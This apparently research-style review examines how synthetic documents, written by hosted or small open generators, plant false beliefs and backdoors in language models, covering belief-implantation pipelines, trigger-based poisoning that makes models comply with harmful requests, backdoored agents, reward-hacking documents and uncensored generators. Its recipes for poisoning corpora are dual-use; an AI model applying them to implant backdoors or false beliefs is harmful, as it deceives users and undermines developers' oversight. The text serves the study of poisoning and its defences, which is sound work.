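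Researchers who need the identical corpus can reuse the saved documents, whichever model wrote them. Tice and colleagues released their synthetic text, so others can train on it without running any of the six generators. A fixed generator is more useful to researchers who want to change the experiment. For example, a researcher who moves the Harrow Quay market from Tuesday to Friday, or doubles the length of the articles, would want to be sure that nothing else about the writing has changed.

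### Harmful text and realistic attackers

Running the generator locally keeps harmful text away from other companies only if the target model and the judge also run locally, which requires open models for both. Souly and colleagues, for example, sent harmful answers to two hosted OpenAI models, to GPT-3.5-turbo as training examples and to GPT-4o for judging, so a local generator would not have kept that text in house. Harmless claims, such as the one about the Harrow Quay market day, don't need to be kept in house.

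An attacker with little money would not have to use a small free model, which weakens the argument from realism. At the hosted price, the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' smallest successful gibberish set would cost 21 cents, and 100 million tokens would cost $50. Nearly anyone who could influence a training corpus could pay that.

An attacker who wants to avoid notice has a better reason to run a model locally, because a hosted provider can monitor requests and close accounts. This reason applies whatever the attacker's budget, and to open models of any size. A well-equipped attacker could run one of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models that Tice and colleagues used, or something larger. A study that tests only a small generator therefore represents an attacker who wants to avoid notice and has limited hardware.

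Text that people have posted is more realistic than anything a generator produces, but researchers can't control its content as closely. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on Facebook posts that wrongly reported more than 180 arrests for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. The training data contained 100 passages from these posts, about 4,500 tokens in total. In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, the trained model asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

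### What a weaker generator might get wrong

A small model has less factual knowledge than a large one and is more likely to give inconsistent details. It might put the Harrow Quay market on Tuesday in the headline and on Thursday four paragraphs later. When the planted claim contradicts a widely known fact, the model might also state the true fact instead.

Churina and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much such slips would matter. They continued the training of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text that consisted only of statements about 52 chosen facts, and varied the share of statements that were false. When 10% were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27% to 33%, and at both 90% and 100% it was above 55%. (The abstract puts 50% in the highest group too, but the detailed results do not.)

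If a generator accidentally included the true claim in one document out of ten, the result would resemble the 90% condition, which worked about as well as entirely false text. Roughly half of the effect would be lost if this happened in half the documents. The comparison is approximate because the models tested had already learned the correct answers, and their extra training included no unrelated text. A target model has no existing knowledge of Harrow Quay to compete with the planted claim, but contradictory documents might still make its answers about the day inconsistent.

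Some mistakes probably matter more than others. *Believe It or Not* found that a notice of falsehood did little to protect the target model from plausible claims, but when the researchers instead told the model to pretend that the information was true, training no longer implanted the belief effectively. A generator that slips into make-believe, perhaps by asking readers to imagine a town called Harrow Quay, might therefore weaken the training more than one that gets the bus times wrong. This is a guess, because the researchers added their instruction deliberately and accidental phrases may not have the same effect.

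Failures to follow instructions can also weaken the attack, but they are easier to catch. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to mention the planted word either once or five times, within a given length. Examples with five mentions roughly doubled the attack success rate, so a generator that stopped after one or two would make the attack look weaker than it is, even if its text read well. A program can catch these failures by counting words and mentions. Sun and colleagues discarded any candidate that broke the rules, allowed up to three attempts per example, and kept the most natural acceptable one. A small generator might need more attempts, which cost very little at the prices above.

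Repetition is harder to detect because each document can look fine by itself. A small model may open every news article in the same way or give every visitor to Harrow Quay the same complaint. Several generators together should produce more variety than one, since each repeats different patterns. Tice and colleagues used six, and they also diversified the documents by varying how much the hosted models reasoned before writing. With a mixture, however, researchers can't tell which generator's documents made an experiment succeed, and if one of the generators is hosted, they can't keep its version fixed.

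### Rewriting web pages is an easier task

Some developers use language models to rewrite web pages as cleaner training text. A small model's success at this task would be only indirect evidence that it can write poisoned documents. When rewriting a page, the model can take the facts, their order and much of the vocabulary from the original, whereas a model writing a poisoned document may start with a single false claim and have to invent everything around it without contradicting it.

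The two tasks also have different standards of success. Rewritten pages are useful if they improve a model on average over billions of tokens, so an error on one page hardly matters. A poisoning experiment usually depends on one claim, which has to appear correctly in document after document.

A rewriting model may drop a claim even when the claim is in its input. Graf and colleagues ran several kinds of poisoned text through a rewriting step like those developers use in data curation. The rewriting removed the gibberish and prompt-repeating attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. Losing the other third helps defenders, but it also suggests that a generator's fluent output may omit the intended claim. The smallest model that rewrites pages well could therefore be too small to compose poisoned documents reliably.

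### When an attack fails

Results from a small generator are easier to interpret when the attack succeeds. If documents from a 7-billion-parameter model plant a false belief in the target model, documents from a stronger model probably would too. If they fail, the cause could be the generator, the amount of text, the choice of claim or the target model. This ambiguity matters most in tests of a defence, because a filter that catches clumsy documents might miss well-written ones. Researchers can reduce it by repeating part of the experiment with a stronger generator and changing nothing else.

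Better writing does not make every experiment succeed, as Jose and Stastny found with their two Claude models. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model much too large to count as small, on the documents that defended reward hacking. They hoped that a model which considered reward hacking acceptable would not turn to other misbehaviour if it later learned to reward hack. At first the documents seemed to work. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking when asked directly, and it held to that view in debates and under hostile instructions.

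The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reward hack. Its average score on ten measures of misbehaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to reward hack without being trained on the documents, so the documents appear to have increased misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny suspect that synthetic documents can add a new association to a model more easily than they can override an old one, in this case the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. If a small open model had written the documents, the researchers could easily have blamed the result on the generator instead.

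## How a generator is instructed to produce a varied set of documents

A generator given the same request ten thousand times will write much the same document each time. Researchers avoid this by having it plan a collection first and then write each document from a different part of the plan. Several of the studies already described start from a method published in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025). Wang, Griffin and colleagues used it to change what a model believes, and they loosely define believing a claim as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts.

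### From one claim to a plan

Suppose a researcher wants a target model to believe that the swing bridge at Harrow Quay, the invented town, turns for boats once a day, at noon, and holds up road traffic for twenty minutes. Under Wang and colleagues' recipe, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher describes, over several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true. Wang and colleagues call this the universe context. Here it might explain that the harbour master used to turn the bridge on request, and fixed the hour after the school bus got stuck once too often.
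2. A short list of key facts summarises the description: one turn a day, at noon, for twenty minutes, and a boat that misses it waits until tomorrow.
3. For each key fact, the generator lists types of document that might mention it, such as newspaper reports, council minutes and sailing guides.
4. The generator expands each type into particular ideas. One idea for the minutes is that the sailing club asks for a second turn.
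5. The generator writes several documents from each idea.
6. A model criticises each draft and rewrites it.

Some teams then discard some of the documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* filtered them for coherence and relevance to their topic. It kept 200 to 500 documents per fact for a variant of the training that also puts the facts in the prompt.

The universe context specifies details that the generator would otherwise make up differently each time. *Believe It or Not* gives the example of a false law under which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, which raises the question of whether the Earth's year changes length or something keeps it the same. For the bridge, the difficult case is an ambulance that arrives at five past twelve. If the context doesn't cover this case, one document will have the ambulance wait and another will have the bridge swing back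 early.

The lists of types and ideas supply the variety. Hu and colleagues controlled this variety more tightly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 list 20 broad domains, 500 topics within each, and up to 50 writing styles, then generated each document from one topic and one style. About 10,000 list entries therefore yield up to 500,000 combinations. For the bridge, ten subjects (buses, weddings, fishing and so on) and twelve document types would make 120 different requests. A program can combine the entries, so the generator doesn't need a record of what it has already suggested.

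### The same fact in three documents

A news item might use the bridge as the cause of a small event:

> A wedding party reached St Anne's twenty minutes late on Saturday after the swing bridge turned at noon with the bride's car still on the quay side.

A council minute can record an argument about the rule:

> Item 6. The sailing club requested a second daily turn of the bridge. The harbour master advised that this would delay the school bus. Members agreed to keep the single turn at noon.

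A travel note can be almost entirely about consequences:

> If you are coming by boat, be ready to leave by quarter to twelve. If you miss the noon turn, you will be here until tomorrow, so bring something for supper.

The news item is the weakest of the three as training material, because a reader could take noon for the time of one particular turn. A good revision would change "turned at noon" to "made its daily turn at noon". Edits like this seem to matter a great deal. *Believe It or Not* describes an experiment in which Claude revised a set of poor documents with different aims. Making the documents agree better with the universe context, or state its content more directly, greatly increased the target model's belief. Making them more realistic did much less. Whether the people and institutions in the documents were real, invented or missing made no difference.

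Dropping the weddings and only explaining the bridge would probably make the training documents less effective. When the same team trained on plain explanatory text, with no fictional document around it, the result was worse than with documents containing the same number of tokens. The best documents appear to have an ordinary reason to exist and also state the claim clearly.

### Repetition and contradiction

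If the generator writes 500 news items about the bridge and the bride's car appears in 200 of them, the target model would probably still learn when the bridge turns. *Believe It or Not* tested the effect of variety by fixing the corpus at 40,000 documents and varying the number of distinct requests behind them. The least varied corpus only paraphrased the universe context. Variety had little effect on answers to direct questions about the implanted fact, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in related problems. A target model trained on these repetitive news items might therefore answer that the bridge turns at noon, but then plan a delivery round that crosses it at 12:10.

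Wang and colleagues trained on a million tokens of paraphrase and a million tokens of revised documents, and found the two about equally good on their strictest test. In that test, they showed the model a true and a false account and asked which was more likely. This is still a direct question about the fact, so it would not reveal the weakness that the later experiment found.

Some contradictions come from the generator's general knowledge. Many real swing bridges turn when a boat asks, so a generated sailing guide may advise skippers to call ahead. The word "closed" is ambiguous, since a swing bridge that is closed to cars is open to boats. Lively council minutes may end with members voting for the second turn, which would make every other document out of date.

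A bug in Wang and colleagues' pipeline showed how much damage it can do to leave the universe context out when generating first drafts. They first reported that revising the drafts drastically strengthened the implanted beliefs, and for some facts made the difference between belief and disbelief. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that the model writing the first drafts had not received the context, so some drafts were inconsistent with it. Revision had been removing statements of the true fact and unfilled name placeholders. After they fixed the bug, revision gave a more modest benefit.

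*Believe It or Not* likewise found that one round of revision helps, while a second leaves belief unchanged or slightly weaker. Models that rated Wang and colleagues' documents judged the revised ones to be more consistent but less realistic.

### Where a small model would probably fail first

These results come from hosted generators. Claude did the revising for Wang and colleagues, and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the documents for most of the experiments in *Believe It or Not*. Neither team tested each step separately with a small open model, so any account of where such a model would fail is a prediction.

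The first two steps should cause little trouble, because a person can write the universe context and the key facts in an afternoon. The list of ideas is riskier, because a small model may produce thirty good ideas for documents about a bridge and then start repeating them under new names. This repetition is easy to spot and can easily be prevented with a grid of subjects and document types.

Drafting is harder to fix. Wang and colleagues gave the generator the full universe context at every step, but a small model given several paragraphs of background may stop using some of it by the end of a long article. Its drafts would then resemble those the bug produced. Shorter documents should help, and those in *Believe It or Not* averaged about 500 tokens.

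Revision would probably fail first, because a model that misses a contradiction while writing may also miss it while checking. Suppose 15 of every 100 drafts contradict the noon rule. If a checker catches and removes ten of them, five of the remaining 90 documents are bad, or 5.6%. If the small model checks its own work and catches only five, ten of the remaining 95 are bad, or 10.5%. A program that searches for times of day would catch some of these contradictions, but it would miss the sailing guide that tells skippers to call ahead, which mentions no time.

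Researchers can also divide the work between models. Jose and Stastny used the larger of their two Claude models to generate ideas and the smaller to write the documents. The same division could suit a small open generator, because planning takes little text. If 4,000 ideas of 50 tokens each lead to 40,000 documents of 500 tokens each, the ideas total 200,000 tokens, or 1% of the documents' 20 million. A stronger planner would therefore add little to the cost, although the documents would no longer be the work of a small model alone.

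The number of documents needed is also manageable. In *Believe It or Not*, models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, training on substantially fewer distinct documents, repeated to keep the amount of training the same, did not weaken the belief. For one implausible claim, cutting from 40,000 documents to 2,000 reduced belief on open questions from 80% to 50%. The claim about the bridge is plausible, so a researcher could probably have a small model write 10,000 documents and keep the best 2,000.

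### How deep the implanted beliefs go

*Believe It or Not* finetuned models, mostly Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, treating them as ordinary pretraining text and mixing in the same number of ordinary web pages. It also put a short tag before each synthetic document and excluded the tag from the training loss. Without these measures, the model tended to mention the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

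The team implanted 24 false facts, ranging from believable news to a cubic law of gravity, and tested the results in three ways. The first test checked whether the model used a false fact when the prompt didn't mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models usually applied the false fact in such tasks, unless it was egregious.

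The second was whether the model kept the belief when challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and they had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact over four turns. Most beliefs survived both. Letting Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. Models that had only read the false fact in a prompt often gave it up.

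The third test used probes, simple classifiers that try to distinguish true from false statements using a model's internal activity. Ordinary probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true. In a harder version of the test, on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained probes on a mixture that included both true and false implanted facts. These probes identified most of the false ones, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about conceivable earlier events.

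Plausibility explains much of this pattern. On most measures, the probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts in how well training worked (r² near 0.6). Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency. Their gravity model used the cubic law to solve a physics problem, but identified the inverse-square law as correct when shown both versions side by side.

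Nothing in a target model's earlier training contradicts the bridge's noon turn at Harrow Quay, so this fact is among the easiest to implant. It is therefore a good first test of a generator, though success would be poor evidence that the documents could overturn something the model already knows. Side effects on other beliefs may also be limited. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that control beliefs in Llama-3 8B stayed largely stable compared with other categories of belief.

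### When later training builds on the belief

Wang and colleagues trained some of their models further on mathematical reasoning and found that the implanted beliefs did not weaken. Jose and Stastny had a more demanding goal: they wanted a belief to change what a model learns from later training on the same subject.

Their documents defending reward hacking backfired, as described earlier, which is more puzzling because the same idea worked as a prompt in the same study. When the researchers put it into the prompt during reinforcement learning, a method called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to reward hack but showed about as little other misbehaviour as models that had never learned to. The idea failed when the model learned it from documents, even though the model endorsed it when questioned.

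Lack of text is unlikely to explain the result, since the corpus held about 200 million tokens, ten times as many as *Believe It or Not* used per fact. Chance is also unlikely, although there were only four runs with the documents and five without. Every run with the documents scored worse than every run without them. A permutation test, which measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a gap at least this large, gave p = 0.008. That is the lowest possible value for this test, because nine runs split this way can be labelled in only 126 ways.

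Jose and Stastny blamed the failure on the existing link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. To check whether documents could steer later learning at all, they wrote another set that tied reward hacking to particular ethical stances it had no previous connection with. Models trained on these documents adopted those stances when they later learned to reward hack. In both experiments the model appeared to have absorbed the intended belief, so the researchers could not have used the usual questions to predict which one would work.

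O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, avoided the old link by inventing a word. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about a special mode, named by a token the model had never seen, in which AI systems may behave unsafely for research. They then trained the model to give risky medical, financial and sporting advice in that mode, and tested it outside the mode. With the most varied set of documents, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but no documents. On six broader tests, its average misalignment rate was 17%, compared with 41% for the model trained without documents.

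This fits the idea that adding new associations is easier than replacing old ones. The support is weak, though, because the benefit did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters in the same family. Prompts resembling the training prompts also brought back some of the bad behaviour, and ordinary inoculation prompting still did better at preventing risky advice.

*Believe It or Not* doesn't contradict either study, because it tested isolated facts and lists values and larger systems of belief as unexamined. A target model that passes every question about the bridge has learned about the bridge, but its answers are little help in predicting how it would interpret later training about boats.

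### Documents about how AI systems behave

Some generated documents describe the kind of system that will train on them. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to reward hack, without demonstrating it, can raise or lower the trained model's rate of reward hacking. Tice and colleagues applied this idea to pretraining, using the 14.9 million documents and six generators described earlier.

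The documents were based on scenarios rather than facts. Claude Opus 4.5 read blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety, then wrote 4,174 questions that each put an AI system in a difficult position and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. For 2,671 of these questions, the generators wrote documents about AI systems in similar positions. In each document, the AI chose one of the two actions, and the document explained why it avoided the other. The documents included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries. The generators wrote about 2,800 documents for each choice in each scenario, or roughly 2 million tokens, which is within the range that *Believe It or Not* found necessary for a single fact.

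The researchers kept the other 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, out of the document generation. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and measured how often each chose the misaligned action:

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
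| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The generated documents made up about 1% of the training tokens, ten times the usual share for a poisoning attack. The good examples had a large effect that extended to the held-out questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to them. Choosing at random between two actions would give 50%, so the figure of 51% is poor evidence that the model had learned to prefer misbehaviour. The held-out questions also came from the same writer in the same format, so part of the improvement could reflect a learned preference for answers that sound aligned.

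Post-training narrowed the differences but did not remove them. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is the opposite of what a poisoner would want. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

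Adding the good examples only during midtraining was enough to get most of the benefit. Midtraining was the last tenth of base-model training and used better-quality data. Average performance on standard benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points.

Anthropic has reported a related result with documents about a model spec, a statement of how a model should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if their midtraining documents described different specs. In experiments on aligning Claude, Anthropic also used synthetic documents together with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and found that all three helped lower the misalignment rate. However, Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of alignment midtraining often disappeared after further post-training and did not extend to more realistic tests.

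### Prose and dialogue in the agent study

Hu and colleagues borrowed the idea behind synthetic document finetuning for an attack on AI agents, which carry out actions on a computer as well as writing text. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the grid of topics and styles described above to generate two kinds of poisoned document: dialogues in which an assistant performed the unwanted action when the trigger appeared, and ordinary technical prose that stated this rule as if it were fact.

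Hu and colleagues added the documents to the pretraining data at a rate of 0.1%, then turned each model into an agent with clean post-training. At the end of training, prose worked at least as well as dialogue for every combination of model size and trigger type, and usually much better. Their explanation is that a model learns from dialogue to imitate a response tied to a particular conversation format, but learns from prose what a situation calls for. Clean post-training teaches the agent to use its tools without correcting that knowledge. The attack was barely visible after pretraining and emerged during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned the conversation format it would use.

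The prose came in 50 styles and the dialogues in only 20. Given what *Believe It or Not* found about varied documents, the greater variety of the prose could account for some of the difference.

In the strongest setting, which combined prose with a trigger that arises naturally in the agent's work, success after all post-training rose with the size of the target model:

| Target model | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts |
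|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% |

If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% over 32 attempts. With a trigger that the attacker has to plant in the agent's input, the largest model reached only 10.5% on the same measure.

All three targets were small models, but a hosted model wrote the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues did not try a weaker generator, which would have to state an invented rule naturally in thousands of technical documents without getting it wrong or explaining it away. That is harder than placing a noon bridge in a sailing guide.

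## Refusals, uncensored models and harmless stand-ins

A generator has no reason to refuse to write council minutes about the noon bridge at Harrow Quay. But some poisoning studies need text that is harmful in itself, such as answers to dangerous questions, and developers train most chat models to decline such requests. A generator may also fail because it doesn't know enough about the subject. This can look like a refusal, but it affects an experiment differently.

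### Refusal and ignorance

An outright refusal is easy to recognise, but a partial one is harder because the model still writes about the topic, keeping the text general and omitting whatever would make it harmful. A model that lacks knowledge may write equally general text, or fill the gaps with wrong details. If a vague sailing guide to Harrow Quay becomes precise once the prompt contains the facts about the bridge, the generator lacked knowledge. If the guide stays vague although the prompt supplies everything it needs, the cause is more likely to be refusal or, in a small model, difficulty using a long prompt.

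In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data can keep a model ignorant of a subject. They removed documents on dual-use biology, which has both medical and dangerous applications, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter used a keyword list and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. On the harder of two tests of the subject, the filtered models scored near chance, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

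This ignorance was hard to reverse, even when the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, consistently fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps.

The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. They did well on 1,000 multiple-choice questions when given the abstract of a relevant paper. Synthetic document pipelines also put the relevant facts in the prompt, so filtering a generator's training data would limit what it writes from memory more than what it writes from supplied material.

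Filtering training data also seems to have less effect on a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests than on its knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for removing precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for preventing tendencies that don't need such knowledge, such as toxicity or trying to comply. This is a hypothesis based on comparing experiments that differ in several ways.

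If it is right, filtering would prevent few of the poisoned documents described so far, because writing a biased comparison of two brands, a false date or an insult requires no specialised knowledge. Filtering would matter for documents whose harm lies in accurate technical detail. The evidence about generators is indirect, because these small models answered test questions rather than writing documents.

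The same team also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hosted model, rewrite the biology texts with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and mixed the rewritten texts into the last stage of pretraining. Adding them did not clearly work better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the texts taught the models enough about the field to guess well on the tests, and that rewriting each document separately produced no coherent set of false beliefs. A shared universe context, like the one for the bridge, is meant to prevent the second problem.

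### How partial refusal skews a dataset

A generator that refuses only some requests produces a dataset that looks complete but contains too many mild cases. Researchers are less likely to notice this than a generator that refuses every request, which stops the experiment.

Suppose a researcher requests answers to 1,000 harmful questions, half of them mild and half severe, and the generator refuses 10% of the mild questions and 80% of the severe ones. That leaves 450 mild answers and 100 severe ones, so the severe share has fallen from 50% to 18%. Suppose also that a target model trained on these answers later complies with 90% of mild requests and 30% of severe ones. The attack success rate then depends on the test questions:

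- if the test set has the same skewed mixture, the rate is (450 × 90% + 100 × 30%) ÷ 550 = 79%;
- if the test set is half mild and half severe, as the researcher intended, the rate is 60%.

The skewed test makes the attack look more successful than it is. The balanced test can make it look less successful than it is. The target model saw only 100 examples of severe requests, but the researcher may conclude that poisoning cannot teach a model to comply with them.

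Asking again after each refusal only partly solves the problem. The generator may eventually answer all the severe questions, but probably with the mildest answers it could give. Some answers will consist of warnings and general advice, which a filter that searches for refusal phrases would accept, and the target model would then learn to answer the same way. It is better to record refusals by category, fill the gaps within each category, and report the final mixture.

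Models can also refuse to write harmless documents. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 questions from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, and the model refused 6% of them. A similar model might occasionally decline to write a Harrow Quay newsletter on killing barnacles. At that rate few documents would be lost, but the losses would be concentrated in particular topics.

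### Where researchers get harmful text

Researchers can avoid refusals by using existing text, as Zhang and colleagues did with unsafe replies from HH-RLHF. Other teams can then check the same data. However, the researchers are limited to the topics and severity that the original collectors chose. A public safety dataset may also be part of the training that later teaches the target model to refuse, which would make the backdoor unusually easy to remove.

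Souly and colleagues started with StrongReject, a public set of harmful questions, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 2,000 similar ones. They kept only those that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused, and removed training questions that closely resembled test questions. Llama supplied the refusals, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a hosted model whose refusals they had bypassed, wrote the harmful answers. GPT-4o then checked that each harmful answer complied with the request and that each refusal declined it.

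From this material they built three kinds of training example: ordinary harmless instructions with answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer. The last two kinds were always equal in number:

poisoned examples = refusals = (all examples − harmless examples) ÷ 2

A set of 10,000 examples with 9,800 harmless ones therefore contains 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals. The refusals teach the target model to comply only when the trigger is present. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it.

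The researchers discarded questions that Llama would answer, because compliance shows that a backdoor works only if the model would otherwise refuse. This favours severe cases, since it removes the milder questions that Llama would answer. A question also could supply a poisoned example only if GPT-3.5-Turbo gave an answer that GPT-4o accepted. The data therefore cover questions that one model refused and another answered, which may not represent harmful requests in general.

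GPT-4o also judged the finished target models, using a version of the same grading instructions. If it misclassified some empty answers as compliant, those answers could have entered the training data, and a target model that imitated them would have counted as a success. Using a second judge or having people read a sample would reduce this risk.

Llama was the only small open model that wrote answers for this dataset, and it wrote only the refusals, so the experiment provides no evidence that a small open model can write the harmful answers.

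### The supply of uncensored models

A researcher who wants a small open model to write harmful text can choose from many uncensored ones. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, lists 3,471 repositories of original uncensored models and 8,164 of compressed copies. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of all entries.

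These totals count repositories, several of which may hold the same parameters, and they depend on how GPT-5 sorted the candidates into categories. The copies make it likely that a model will remain available for repeat experiments if its maker deletes it. But a compressed copy may not produce exactly the same text as the original, so researchers should save the version they used.

An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found 11,598 uncensored models on the same site. The two totals do not show a trend, because Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, even if no one had altered it. Their most downloaded example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model that its developer released without moderation. They inferred most of their labels from the models and datasets that each model was derived from, then tested a random sample of 84 and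 found all of them uncensored. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.5%.

Both surveys are about misuse. Lin and colleagues study cybercrime, and 10a Labs traced the models to 1,643 applications, classing 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A model that generates training documents has to follow a plan, keep its facts consistent and vary its style over thousands of documents, and its willingness to answer harmful questions is no evidence that it can do this.

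An uncensored model may still refuse some requests. Lin and colleagues tested one model with 7 billion parameters that had a response success rate of 92.73%. If the failures were concentrated among the most severe requests, the dataset would still be skewed, though much less than in the example above. Removing a model's refusals might also change how it writes. Researchers could check this by having the original and altered models write the same harmless documents, such as ones about the bridge, and comparing the results.

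### The argument for harmless stand-ins

Many researchers avoid harmful text altogether by planting a harmless stand-in, such as switching to German. Souly and colleagues give a detailed case for this choice, mostly about measurement. To carry a result over from the stand-in to a harmful behaviour, however, a researcher needs several premises:

1. Researchers cannot measure compliance with harmful requests while a model is still in pretraining.
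2. They can measure the stand-in at that stage, and the result does not depend much on how capable the model is.
3. Models learn the two behaviours in similar ways.
4. Later training affects the two behaviours in similar ways.
5. The stand-in does little damage if the documents or the trained model spread.

Harmful compliance cannot be measured during pretraining, because the trigger makes no visible difference until safety training has taught the model to refuse. To measure it, Souly and colleagues would have had to finish each pretraining run and then add instruction and safety training, and they would have learned little about how the backdoor developed. This difficulty does not apply to every harmful behaviour. They class inserting vulnerabilities into code as something a model would not normally do even during pretraining, so a trigger for it could have a visible effect earlier. The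 difficulty also does not apply to fine-tuning, where they planted harmful compliance directly.

The stand-in is easier to measure. A program can identify German, whereas scoring harmfulness requires a judge, and a more capable model may score higher simply because it writes more useful answers. Souly and colleagues also prefer language switching to gibberish because it is a specific change in the output rather than a general collapse. The target model's ability still matters somewhat, since a model that knows little German could learn when to switch but fail to do so.

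Some evidence suggests that models learn the two behaviours in similar ways. Souly and colleagues planted both in GPT-3.5-Turbo by fine-tuning, and for both, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data. For German, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. GPT-3.5-Turbo also wrote the German answers, so the generator and target were the same hosted model.

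This supports a general pattern but not a particular number. In the German experiment, changing only the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, changed the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed more examples than Llama to learn harmful compliance. Even the pattern may depend on the set-up. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a small open target model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to reply in German when a prompt contained a certain name. Without clean data, 15,000 poisoned examples had no effect however long the training lasted, while about 50,000 were enough. When the researchers fixed the size of the training set and raised the poisoned share, German replies became more common and then less common. If clean data can strengthen a harmless stand-in in one experiment and hardly matter in another, a researcher can't assume that a harmful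 behaviour will respond to it in either way.

The premise about later training is the weakest. Real safety training includes many harmful requests with refusals, so it directly counteracts a backdoor that makes a model comply. It doesn't similarly counteract one that makes a model respond in German, so Souly and colleagues had to imitate safety training with German questions answered in English. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor without removing it completely, but no one knows how closely they resemble real safety training. A stand-in may therefore last longer after ordinary post-training than a harmful behaviour would. Of the four attacks Zhang and colleagues tested, only harmful compliance had no measurable effect after post-training. This fits the concern, but the evidence is only suggestive because their models gave incoherent answers.

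A model that unexpectedly answers in German is a nuisance at worst, and a generator will rarely refuse to write the documents used to train it. But a harmless stand-in cannot show whether the generator would write the harmful documents. A small open model that writes excellent German dialogues might refuse half of the harmful ones, or write only the mild half. Stand-ins are also a poor guide to how long a harmful backdoor would last. They are most useful for studying how the target model learns, for example how the number of poisoned documents relates to the size of the corpus.

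### Harmless poison in public models

Two groups have placed stand-ins in large general-purpose models that they trained and released with their data. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. Souly and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter in their main experiments, which would have given the smaller Apertus model only 160 billion tokens. Apertus therefore allows a test of poisoning under much heavier training, which is closer to current practice.

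The team wanted benign behaviours that later training could easily overwrite. One set of documents contains false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact. These are written as fan-site posts, conversations with an assistant, and dense paragraphs that repeat the claim in different words. The other set has 50 conversations, each included twice, that train the model to reply in German when a trigger appears. In the appendix describing the documents, the team says they were synthetically generated but does not name the generator.

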